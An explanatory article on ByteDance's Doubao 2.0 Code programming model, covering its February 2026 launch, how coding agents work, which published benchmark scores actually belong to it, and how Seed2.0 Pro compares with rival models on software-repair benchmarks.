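# Doubao 2.0 Code, ByteDance's programming model

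## What Doubao 2.0 Code is and why ByteDance released it

Doubao 2.0 Code (full name Doubao-Seed-2.0-Code) is a large language model for writing and repairing software. ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, released it on 14 February 2026 as one of four models in its Seed2.0 family. The other three, Seed2.0 Pro, Lite and Mini, are general-purpose models. Most of what ByteDance has published about the family covers those three, so Doubao 2.0 Code is unusually hard to judge.

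Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, builds general language models, image and video generators, and systems that prove theorems. In February 2025, ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president at Google DeepMind, to lead it, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). Doubao is the company's consumer chatbot app, and the models are named after it. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells other companies access to the models in mainland China. TRAE, ByteDance's AI code editor, lets developers write code and hand parts of the work to a model. It has separate Chinese and international editions.

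### The launch of 14 February 2026

ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) introduced three general-purpose models of different sizes "along with a dedicated Code model". ByteDance made the whole family available to developers through Volcano Engine's API, which lets their programs call the models over a network. It also wrote that the Pro and Code models had launched on the Doubao app and TRAE, but did not specify which model was available on which product.

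The pairing of models with products comes from press reports. 环球网's *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力* (2026), a launch-day story on a Chinese news site, reports that Seed2.0 Pro is in the Doubao app, desktop client and web version, where users select it by choosing "Expert" mode. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Doubao 2.0 Code is in TRAE. The table combines these reports with the roles that ByteDance assigns to the general models on its product page, *Seed2.0*.

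| Model | Intended role | Where users could reach it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | Long chains of reasoning, complex workflows | Doubao app, desktop and web ("Expert" mode); Volcano Engine API |
| Seed2.0 Lite | A balance of output quality and speed | Volcano Engine API |
| Seed2.0 Mini | Many simultaneous requests, batch generation | Volcano Engine API |
| Doubao 2.0 Code | Software development | TRAE; Volcano Engine API |

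The TRAE entry probably applies only to the Chinese edition. In an exchange in the China newsletter ChinaTalk, one user reported that their downloaded copy of TRAE offered only Western models, though a subscriber to Volcano Engine's coding plan could connect it with an API key.

### ByteDance's case for an "agent era"

In AI, an agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions instead of answering a single question. ByteDance presented Seed2.0 as a model family for the "Agent era", in which models would take part in scientific research and complex software development.

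ByteDance writes that language models now solve very hard contest problems but still fail to complete practical jobs from start to finish, such as building a well-designed, fully working small app in one pass. It attributes this partly to the length of real jobs, which run through many stages, whereas a contest problem ends in one answer. Existing agents are poor at constructing an efficient workflow and at gaining experience over a long stretch of work. The other cause it gives is that industry-specific knowledge appears only rarely in the text from which models learn (the "long tail"), so a model that excels at mathematics and code can be of little help in a specialised setting.

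ByteDance's remedy addresses the models' gaps in knowledge better than their difficulty with long tasks. The Seed team says it systematically strengthened the models' long-tail knowledge. For long tasks, it reports better instruction-following, which it calls a foundation for multi-step work, but it does not explain in the launch post how it trained the models for that.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), the family's technical report, concedes "considerable gaps with Claude", the models of the American company Anthropic, in coding. It gives two examples, both tests of long jobs. SWE-Evo tests the further development of existing programs, and NL2Repo tests whether an agent can build a whole repository (the complete set of files that make up a program) from a written description. ByteDance launched the family for the agent era, which would call for long coding jobs like these.

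Those jobs also shaped the team's advanced evaluations, which cover scientific discovery, "vibe coding", learning from supplied documents, and real-world tasks. In vibe coding, a person describes the program they want and the model writes the code. The team uses the scores to compare models and to guide the development of the next ones.

None of this quite explains why the family needed a separate Code model. Demand on Volcano Engine is a weak explanation, because coding had one of the smaller shares of use among customers who had agreed to share their usage data. The largest use was extracting and analysing information from unstructured material. The sample is limited to those customers, however, and provides little information about developers working inside an editor.

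The *Seed2.0 Model Card* offers a better clue in its analysis of how developers use coding agents. They used them far more for the visible part of websites and apps than for servers. Vue.js, a toolkit for building web pages, had more than three times the use of its rival React, which reflects Chinese developers' habits. Bug fixing was the most common type of task, ahead of reorganising code and writing documentation. The team also writes that it has different priorities for different products. For Doubao, it prioritises following instructions, long-tail knowledge and stability across long texts. For TRAE, it prioritises reasoning about code and the quality of generated web pages. This difference would be a sensible reason to build two models, but that is an inference, because the team mentions it when discussing Seed2.0 Pro's results and does not apply it to Doubao 2.0 Code.

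### A release timed for the Lunar New Year

The launch date is easier to explain. In *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that several Chinese companies were releasing models around the Lunar New Year, when hundreds of millions of people gather with their families. During the previous year's holiday, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had become famous worldwide with a model comparable to OpenAI's best, apparently developed at a fraction of the cost. ByteDance and its rival Alibaba had not expected this.

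In 2026 the industry was waiting for another DeepSeek model, and Baptista, a journalist, thinks ByteDance probably wanted to prevent a repeat. The timing was deliberate. The Information, an American technology publication, had reported on 29 January that ByteDance and Alibaba were both about to release flagship models around the holiday. ByteDance had also released Seedance 2.0, a video generator, two days before Seed2.0.

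ByteDance was defending Doubao's lead over rival AI assistants. Figures published in December 2025 by the data company QuestMobile put Doubao's weekly users at 155 million, compared with 81.6 million for DeepSeek and, according to Caixin, 20.8 million for Tencent's Yuanbao. The lead was shrinking by February. On 6 February, Alibaba announced that it would spend 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) on coupons for users of its Qwen app. Baptista reports that Qwen's daily users then jumped from 7 million to 58 million, 23 million fewer than Doubao had that same day. On the day ByteDance launched Seed2.0, Doubao ranked third among free iPhone downloads in China, behind assistants from Alibaba and Ant Group.

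These numbers count people who chat with a consumer app. They explain a big release in mid-February, but they have very little to do with a model for programmers, because that model's success depends on how well it performs inside an editor.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software, called the harness. The model outputs a request for an action, the harness carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model outputs its next request. The harness also supplies the tools, instructions and working environment.

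For example, a user might report that a program crashes whenever someone leaves a yes-or-no setting blank in its settings file. The harness sends the model this report, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, typically for searching, reading and editing files and for running commands. The model might first request a search of the project for the function that converts text into true or false. The harness runs the search and returns a list of files and line numbers. The model then requests the most likely file, which contains the cause of the crash. The function accepts "yes", "no" and a few other words, and raises an error for anything else, including a blank value.

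Next, the model writes the edit, perhaps two lines that make the function return false for a blank value. The harness saves the change to disk. The model then requests that the harness run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. If a test fails, the harness returns the error message, and the model uses it to revise the edit. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of another request, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

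The *Seed2.0 Model Card* describes an agent writing python-decouple, a library for reading settings, from a 39-kilobyte description. The first version raised an error on a blank value when it should have returned false. A test run exposed the failure, and the agent added a line to handle blank values. The next run produced four errors of a different kind, caused by set-up code in the wrong part of the test file. The agent moved that code, and all 22 tests passed.

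The example illustrates the loop well but is rather thin evidence of skill. ByteDance does not name the model that did the work, and the card's stated subject is Pro, Lite and Mini. The agent wrote the 22 tests itself, so passing them mainly shows that the code matched the agent's reading of the description. The account is also a tidied summary, not a raw log. At one point it attributes to this library a line of code from another case in the card, about the web browser qutebrowser.

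That other case better shows what changes when the program already exists. The agent had to move one function from a 484-line file to a 214-line file. Most of the difficulty in such a job is finding out what else depends on the code. Before editing either file, the agent searched the project and found that a third file, which handled downloads, called the function at its old address. It therefore left a pointer so that the old address still worked, moved the relevant tests, and ran both test files. All 56 tests passed.

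Models read and write in tokens, units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. In a coding session, it has to hold the instructions, the bug report, every file the agent has read and every error message so far. SmartBrain API's *bytedance/doubao-seed-2-0-code* (2026), an entry in a reseller's catalogue, gives Doubao 2.0 Code a context window of 256,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 25,000 lines of code, which is plenty for a small project but far too little for a large one, so agents search the code to choose which files to read.

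Long jobs also use many tokens, because a model keeps no memory between calls and the harness normally sends the entire history again at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a job of *n* steps sends 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. A twenty-step job sends 420,000, although its history never grows beyond 40,000. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the total still rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. ByteDance also promoted the model on price, claiming that its tokens cost about a tenth as much as those of comparable models. It argued that this advantage matters most in complex tasks because they use so many tokens.

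Researchers compare models at such work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical bug-fixing task consists of a snapshot of a real project and a description of the fault, and a fix counts only if a given set of tests passes afterwards. Since the model can act only through the harness, the score reflects both. A clumsy search tool or a low limit on steps can lower a capable model's score. ByteDance ran one of its main coding benchmarks, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, in an internal framework, so a developer who uses the same model in a different harness may not get the same result.

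### What ByteDance has not disclosed

A dedicated code model is a language model trained or tuned mainly for programming. Developers can train one from the start mostly on source code, or they can take a finished general model and continue training it on programming tasks. This further training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training reinforces the behavior that led to a reward, such as writing code that passes a test.

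ByteDance has built code models before, and was once quite open about them. Its Seed-Coder family, released in 2025 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), came in base, instruct and reasoning versions under a permissive MIT licence. ByteDance said in *Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning* that it had disclosed how it selected the training data. Volcano Engine then released a commercial model, Doubao-Seed-Code, on 11 November 2025, according to a developer's guide on its website, *豆包编程模型Doubao-Seed-Code深度体验,从零开始构建全栈项目的完整指南*.

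ByteDance published much less detail about Doubao 2.0 Code than about Seed-Coder. The launch post doesn't give the model's size or describe its architecture or training data. The product page describes roles only for Pro, Lite and Mini, and its results tables have no column for the Code model. The team's introduction to the model card also defines the series as Pro, Lite and Mini. These three run from large to small, but ByteDance doesn't say where Doubao 2.0 Code fits among them. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.5* page lists only two models in the later Seed2.1 family, Pro and Turbo, with no separate Code model.

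The biggest obstacle to judging Doubao 2.0 Code is that its relation to Seed2.0 Pro is undisclosed. It could be Pro with further training on programming, in which case Pro's coding scores would be a reasonable minimum to expect. If it is a smaller model that ByteDance built to respond quickly inside an editor, those scores would be closer to a maximum. It could also descend from Doubao-Seed-Code, and then Pro's results would be of little use in predicting its performance.

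## Which published scores belong to the Code model

Two model catalogues, which are websites that collect models' specifications, prices and test results, list four benchmark scores for Doubao 2.0 Code. Probably none of these scores belongs to that model. LLM Reference's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Code* (2026) lists 87.8 on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of contest-style programming problems, and 76.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how many real bug reports a model can resolve. ApXML's *Seed 2.0 Code* lists 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.17 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of language models.

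LLM Reference's figures are Seed2.0 Pro's. ApXML's very probably come from Doubao-Seed-Code, the coding model that ByteDance released three months before Doubao 2.0 Code.

| Score listed for Doubao 2.0 Code | Catalogue | Model that earned it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8 on LiveCodeBench v6 | LLM Reference | Seed2.0 Pro | Exact match in the model card |
| 76.5 on SWE-bench Verified | LLM Reference | Seed2.0 Pro | Exact match in the model card, and the catalogue's own note |
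| 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified | ApXML | Doubao-Seed-Code, very probably | Its reported 78.8% rounds to 0.79 |
| 0.17 on the Intelligence Index | ApXML | Doubao-Seed-Code, very probably | Its index of 16.9 rounds to 0.17 |

### Seed2.0 Pro's scores under another name

The *Seed2.0 Model Card* lists benchmarks in rows and models in columns, so readers can see which model each score belongs to. On LiveCodeBench v6, ByteDance reports 87.8 for Seed2.0 Pro, 81.7 for Lite and 64.1 for Mini. On SWE-bench Verified, it reports 76.5 for Pro and 73.5 for Lite. Both of LLM Reference's figures match Pro's scores exactly.

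The benchmark has to match as well as the number. In the same card, 76.5 is also Claude Opus 4.5's score on BFCL-v4, a test of calling software tools, and 87.8 is also the score that Seed1.8, an earlier ByteDance model, got on questions about videos. But a small difference in score does not rule a model out, because the card sometimes gives two different scores for the same model on the same test. For example, Pro's score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, is 48.5 in one table and 52.1 in another.

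Doubao 2.0 Code has no column in any of the card's tables and no results in the appendices. The appendices contain worked examples rather than scores. These show agents working on a computer-aided design job, an attack on a weakened cipher, two programming tasks and two mathematical proofs. ByteDance credits this work to "Seed2.0" or to Pro.

ByteDance names a "Trae In-House Bench", covering frontend and backend work, among its coding tests, but the results tables have no row for it. That result would have been especially useful because the test is the closest to the job that Doubao 2.0 Code does in TRAE.

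LLM Reference's description credits the Code model with both scores, but a note beside the 76.5 reads "Shares Pro SWE-bench score per launch materials". The site gives no source beside the 87.8, which it recorded on 27 April 2026. ByteDance's own tables give the 76.5 only to Pro, so LLM Reference probably used Pro's score to fill an empty field. The note could also mean that ByteDance announced one score for both models, which would suggest that the two are closely related.

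SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so one complete run can only produce a multiple of 0.2%. A score of 76.5% would require 382.5 resolved tasks, so ByteDance must have averaged several runs or left some tasks out. A separate evaluation of a different model would be unlikely to produce exactly the same score.

### Doubao-Seed-Code, the model from November 2025

Volcano Engine launched Doubao-Seed-Code on 11 November 2025. *Doubao-Seed-Code 实测* (2025), a review by the AI platform 302.AI, describes it as the first programming model in the Doubao family. ByteDance optimised it to work as a coding agent, not just to complete lines of code.

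KrASIA's *ByteDance unit launches Doubao-Seed-Code* (2025) reports that the model worked with TRAE and cost 9.9 yuan for the first month, about 63% below the market average. It also reports that the model could process up to 256,000 "words" per query. This almost certainly means tokens, since 302.AI lists a 256K context for the model. The later Doubao 2.0 Code had a context window of the same size, which makes the two models even easier to confuse.

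The older model could read images as well as text. Opper's *Doubao Seed Code*, a catalogue page that takes its results from Artificial Analysis, gives the model's score as 68% on MMMU-Pro, a test whose questions include pictures. Reading images helps in web development, where a developer may want to supply a screenshot of the page along with its code.

The main claim at launch was a score of 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. According to 302.AI, the model reached this score with TRAE and set a new best result. 302.AI's review ranks the model second overall to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 78.8% would put it ahead on this benchmark, because ByteDance's later model card lists Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. 302.AI was not entirely convinced, and questioned in its headline whether a model that competed so hard on price and scores could handle real code.

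Artificial Analysis reports less favorable results. Doubao-Seed-Code solved 77% of the problems on LiveCodeBench but only 27% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line jobs. It scored 58% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which tests whether an agent can resolve customers' technical problems with tools. Opper ranks the model 199th of 525, although many of the models above it are probably newer.

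### Tracing ApXML's figures

ApXML publishes scores as fractions with two decimal places. Doubao-Seed-Code's 78.8% would become 0.79, while Seed2.0 Pro's 76.5% would become 0.76 or 0.77, depending on rounding. This rules out Pro as the source unless ApXML used a different result for it. ApXML's Intelligence Index figure of 0.17 is also consistent with Doubao-Seed-Code, which Opper lists at 16.9 on an earlier version of the index.

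Either match could be a coincidence. For instance, Doubao 2.0 Code might have its own index score of about 17 if it were a fairly weak model. To help judge how likely that is, the table compares Artificial Analysis's results for Doubao-Seed-Code with ByteDance's results for Doubao 2.0 Code's siblings, the three general Seed2.0 models. The test conditions differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Test | Doubao-Seed-Code | Seed2.0 Pro | Seed2.0 Lite | Seed2.0 Mini |
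|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77 | 87.8 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 79.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 32.4 | 28.2 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 79 | 98.3 | 93.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 83.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 68 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 71.4 |

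Pro and Lite beat Doubao-Seed-Code on every row, several by a wide margin. If Doubao 2.0 Code performed like either of them, its index score should be well above Doubao-Seed-Code's. Mini scores higher than Doubao-Seed-Code on three of the six rows and lower on the other three, so a Code model of about Mini's strength could plausibly have the same index score as Doubao-Seed-Code.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the other figure, because a model of Mini's strength would have to resolve 79% of SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger Lite resolves 73.5% and Pro 76.5%. Specialised training could produce such a model, but an error in the catalogue is a much simpler explanation. The names "Doubao Seed Code" and "Seed 2.0 Code" are easy to confuse when matching a website's entries to scores from elsewhere.

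### What TRAE may have added to the 78.8%

Taken at face value, the 78.8% score would mean that ByteDance's specialised model of November 2025 fixed more bugs than the flagship it released in February 2026. A difference in harness could easily explain this.

SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.8% is exactly 394 of them, which is consistent with a single complete set of submitted fixes. The official SWE-bench site now shows Verified results by default in a view where every model runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python. A result that depended on TRAE does not belong in that view and is not comparable with the scores there.

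ByteDance had already shown how much a harness can add to a model's score. *How Trae Achieves 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao, 2025) describes an agent with an editing tool, a command line, a tool for structured reasoning and a searchable map of the project's classes and functions. In a single run, the agent resolved between 60.6% and 62.8% of the tasks. The team raised the score to 68.2% by running five independent attempts at each task in parallel and using another agent to select one of the resulting fixes.

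Selection helps because a model's success on a given bug varies between attempts. Suppose a model always fixes 300 of the 500 bugs, never fixes 160, and fixes each of the remaining 40 half the time. One run will fix about 320 bugs, or 64%. With five attempts, the chance of failing every time on one of the uncertain bugs is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so at least one attempt will succeed on about 39 of the 40. This brings pass@5, the share of bugs fixed in at least one of five attempts, to about 68%. A perfect selector would score the full 68%, and a real one would score less.

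In Gao's system, selection added between 5.4 and 7.6 percentage points. If ByteDance used the same method in November and gained as much from it, Doubao-Seed-Code would have resolved about 71% to 73% of the tasks in a single run. That would place it below Seed2.0 Pro and close to Lite. The November method may have been different, so this calculation only shows that the apparent decline may not be real.

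The gap between 78.8% and 76.5% is also small, at 11 or 12 tasks. Gao reports single runs of one system that differed by as many as 11 tasks. Even without any selection, a gap of this size would be weak evidence that the older model was better.

### Names, identifiers and release dates

The safest way to identify Doubao 2.0 Code is by the model ID used in API requests. LLM Reference lists the ID on Volcano Engine as doubao-seed-2-0-code-preview-260215. The last six digits appear to be a date, 15 February 2026, one day after the launch. The word "preview" suggests that ByteDance did not consider this version final.

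| Name | Where it appears | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Code | ByteDance's full name; also in discussion on ChinaTalk | Doubao 2.0 Code |
| doubao-seed-2-0-code-preview-260215 | Volcano Engine's API | Doubao 2.0 Code |
| bytedance/doubao-seed-2-0-code | SmartBrain API, a reseller | Doubao 2.0 Code |
| Seed 2.0 Code or Seed-2.0-Code | Catalogues, including ApXML | Doubao 2.0 Code, sometimes with its predecessor's scores |
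| Dola-Seed-2.0-Code | Some listings outside China | Probably Doubao 2.0 Code |
| Doubao-Seed-Code | KrASIA, 302.AI, Opper | The predecessor |

"Dola" is probably the Doubao brand's name abroad. A score under that name needs the same check as any other, because ByteDance could offer a different version of a model outside China. In most of these names, only "2.0" distinguishes the model from its predecessor, so a headline or table that omits it refers to a different model.

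Catalogues disagree on the release date for similar reasons. A November 2025 date is the release date of Doubao-Seed-Code. LLM Reference correctly dates Doubao 2.0 Code to 14 February 2026. ApXML gives 12 August 2026, but this cannot be the first release because LLM Reference had already recorded a score for the model in April. ApXML may have created its entry in August, or another provider may have begun offering the model then.

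ApXML's context length of 262K is the same limit that another site lists as 256K. The window holds 262,144 tokens, which is 256 × 1,024, and some people use "K" to mean 1,024 instead of 1,000.

### Independent tests of Doubao 2.0 Code

Neither catalogue has an independent result that clearly belongs to Doubao 2.0 Code. LLM Reference's two scores come from ByteDance's own tests of Pro. The Intelligence Index is independent, but the figure on ApXML's page appears to be for Doubao-Seed-Code. That page shows one of the best bug-fixing scores in the catalogue alongside an overall rank of 83rd, and both could be wrong for Doubao 2.0 Code.

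Academic papers can cause the same confusion. *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand the architecture of a code repository, cites a ByteDance page called "Doubao Seed 2.0", a title that covers a family of four models. The citation alone doesn't show that the Code model was tested. Anyone quoting a "Seed 2.0" score from a paper should first check the description of the experiments for the exact model.

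A useful outside result would include the API identifier, the harness, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task. The harness and the number of attempts matter most, as the TRAE results show. The SWE-bench site also marks the runs that its own team performed or directly checked. High scores without that mark are reported by the submitter, though they may still be sound.

Developers can also test the model on bugs they have already fixed, as long as some provider still offers it, but the result will be rough. If a model fixes a share *p* of *n* bugs, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that fixes 75 of 100 bugs, this is about 4.3 percentage points, so its long-run success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be between 66% and 84%. Such a test can identify a model that fails badly in a particular codebase, but it could not distinguish two models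 as close as Pro and Lite. Running the competing models on the same bugs helps, because then only the bugs on which they differ affect the comparison.

### What Pro's scores suggest about the Code model

Even if ByteDance disclosed how Doubao 2.0 Code is related to Pro, including which model is larger, Pro's scores would not set a reliable upper or lower limit on Code's score for every test. Lite is smaller than Pro, yet it beats Pro on several of the card's coding-agent benchmarks. It scores 10.6 to Pro's 8.5 on SWE-Evo, which tests software upgrades, and 82.3 to 79.1 on a benchmark of spreadsheet work. Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 55.8 to 45.0.

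Specialised training also makes it harder to infer the Code model's scores from Pro's. If ByteDance trained the Code model heavily on web pages, it could be better than Pro at the frontend work that developers request most, but no better at repairing Python libraries, which is what SWE-bench Verified tests. Pro's scores in mathematics, science and general knowledge are even less useful as a guide, because a company can sacrifice some of those abilities to make a model faster or better at coding.

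A loose estimate for ordinary bug fixing is that Doubao 2.0 Code could score in the low 70s or higher on SWE-bench Verified in a comparable harness. Pro and Lite both resolve roughly three-quarters of the benchmark, and ByteDance would have had little reason to put a dedicated coding model in its own editor if that model were much worse than Lite. This is a guess based on ByteDance's incentives, so it does not belong in a comparison table as a measured score.

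Pro's results are mainly a reason for caution about long jobs. It scored 8.5 on SWE-Evo, failing more than nine in ten of the upgrades, and Lite did only slightly better. Doubao 2.0 Code may have received training that addressed this weakness, but ByteDance has published no score that would show it.

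## Judging the Seed2.0 family on repairing existing software

ByteDance published scores for Seed2.0 Pro and Lite on seven benchmarks relevant to software repair, and none for Mini or Doubao 2.0 Code. At launch, Pro was roughly as good at this work as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two Claude models in ByteDance's comparison, scored higher than Pro on all seven benchmarks.

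The scores don't support a much stronger conclusion. Several of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, and ByteDance compared its own results with rivals' scores from various sources. OpenAI has since found serious faults in two of the benchmarks.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores an attempt

Open-source developers do much of their work in public on GitHub. A user reports a fault in an "issue", and a developer proposes a code change in a "pull request", often with new tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from these records. It contains 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of the same general kind.

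One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function searches the database for a user even when it has received no username, which is wasted work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the developers' fix, which adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

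A model attempting this task receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django from just before the fix. It doesn't see the fix or the tests. It searches and edits the files through a harness to produce a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For the Django issue, a suitable test would try to log in without a username and check that no database query took place. The other set already passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so it catches patches that break something else. An attempt succeeds only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fixes the fault but breaks one unrelated feature scores zero.

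The original SWE-bench had a lot of bad tasks. Some issues were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one, and kept 500 to form SWE-bench Verified.

### What the other six benchmarks change

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, uses the same kind of grading on larger jobs. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the reference fixes often span several files. Each task also includes written requirements and a description of the interface, meaning the functions and names that other code will use. The full benchmark, including the parts Scale AI doesn't publish, has 1,865 tasks, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming.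 To reduce the chance that AI companies had used the code in training, Scale AI chose private code and code under "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source.

SWE Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench extend the format beyond Python. This is more relevant to ByteDance's customers than another Python test, because most of the code in ByteDance's data on coding agents was in web languages such as JavaScript. ByteDance staff helped build Multi-SWE-bench, and at least four of its authors, including the lead author Daoguang Zan, are listed as contributors to the *Seed2.0 Model Card*.

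SWE-Lancer takes its tasks from paid freelance work, so each task has a price a client was willing to pay. ByteDance does not state whether its SWE-Lancer scores are the share of tasks completed or the share of the total payment earned.

Aider Polyglot is the least like real maintenance. Its 225 short exercises, in six languages, are self-contained, so a model does not have to search a large project. It mainly has to write correct code and format its edits so that Aider, the open-source coding assistant the benchmark is named after, can apply them.

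Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives the model a task to complete on the command line instead of an issue to resolve. The tasks cover other subjects besides software engineering, and one of them is the attack on a weakened cipher from ByteDance's worked examples. A good score suggests that a model can install software, run programs and recover from errors, all of which a coding agent needs, but it is weaker evidence that the model can read someone else's code.

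### Seed2.0 Pro against four rivals

The *Seed2.0 Model Card* compares Seed2.0 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its "High" reasoning setting, two Claude models and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 High | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed2.0 Pro's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 4th |
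| SWE-bench Pro | 46.9 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 5th |
| SWE Multilingual | 71.7 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 64.1 | 72.7 | 3rd |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 45.2 | 47.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 5th |
| SWE-Lancer | 49.4 | 48.9 | 56.1 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 2nd |
| Aider Polyglot | 80.0 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 82.2 | 94.2 | 5th |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 45.2 | 56.9 | 4th |

ByteDance writes that Seed2.0 Pro "holds its own" on SWE-bench Pro, where it came last. Across the whole table, it would be fairer to call the model close to Sonnet 4.5, which it clearly leads on three tests and trails by 2.5 points or less on the other four.

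The results in other programming languages are hard to interpret. Seed2.0 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 on SWE Multilingual but loses to both on Multi-SWE-bench, though both tests cover languages other than Python. Oddly, Gemini 3 Flash, Google's smaller model, scored 59.0 on Multi-SWE-bench, well above Gemini 3 Pro and even Opus 4.5. Flash may be better at those tasks, but a difference in test conditions seems just as likely. ByteDance can't have included this benchmark to make its own model look good, since that model finished last, even though ByteDance staff helped write the test.

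Lite was often close behind the larger model, trailing by only 0.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 2 to about 4 points on four other tests. The gap was wider on SWE Multilingual (7.3 points) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (10.8 points). Developers might notice little difference on small fixes, but they would probably notice one when an agent has to run a long series of commands.

### How much of the difference could be chance

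The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a sample of the bugs a model might face, and a different 500 would give a somewhat different score. Seed2.0 Pro solved 76.5% of them, so the standard error of its score is √(0.765 × 0.235 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points.

If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.9² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points. Opus 4.5's 4.4-point lead is then about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in eleven, so the lead is suggestive but is below the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

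This calculation is probably too cautious. Both models took the same test, so only the tasks on which they differed affect the comparison. Opus 4.5 solved 22 more tasks. If it alone solved 41 and Seed2.0 Pro alone solved 19, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 1.5 points, and the lead would be about 2.9 standard errors. The lead would be less convincing if they differed on more tasks. ByteDance has not published results for each task, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the actual counts.

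The same method, again treating the runs as independent, gives very different answers on other tests:

- On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5's lead of 8.5 points is about 3.3 standard errors, assuming that ByteDance used the 731 public tasks.
- On Aider Polyglot, its lead of 12.4 points is about 3.9 standard errors.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 leads Seed2.0 Pro by 6.6 points, which is less than one standard error because the test has fewer than 100 tasks.

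The Aider Polyglot result is therefore the clearest sign of a weakness in Seed2.0 Pro. It is hard to explain, because the benchmark consists of short exercises and Seed2.0 Pro is strong at contest programming. The model may have had trouble with Aider's edit format, in which case the result would matter much less to someone using a different harness.

### Which models ByteDance's test rules favour

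Estimates of sampling error assume that every model took the same test under the same conditions, which was not quite true here. For each rival, ByteDance used the higher of the score in the developer's official documentation and the score from ByteDance's own tests, to avoid underestimating competitors.

This rule helps the rivals, sometimes by a lot. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro in a single harness. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Opus 4.5 51.4% and lists Anthropic's own figure as 51.6%. ByteDance's table has 55.4%, which probably came from its own test. With Anthropic's figure, Opus 4.5's lead over Seed2.0 Pro would shrink from 8.5 points to 4.7 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. Seed2.0 Pro would still be last of the five.

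The newer results on ByteDance's product page include a similar case. They list OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 54.4% on SWE-bench Pro, the same figure OpenAI reported. CAIS measured the model at 50.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and at only 38.3% in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line. The figure ByteDance used put GPT-5.4 Mini 7.5 points ahead of Seed2.0 Pro, while the lowest available figure would have put it 8.6 points behind.

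Taking the higher of two scores for a model raises the average even when the scores differ only by chance. For two independent scores with the same expected value and a standard error of σ, the expected gain is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. On SWE-bench Verified, that would be at most about one point.

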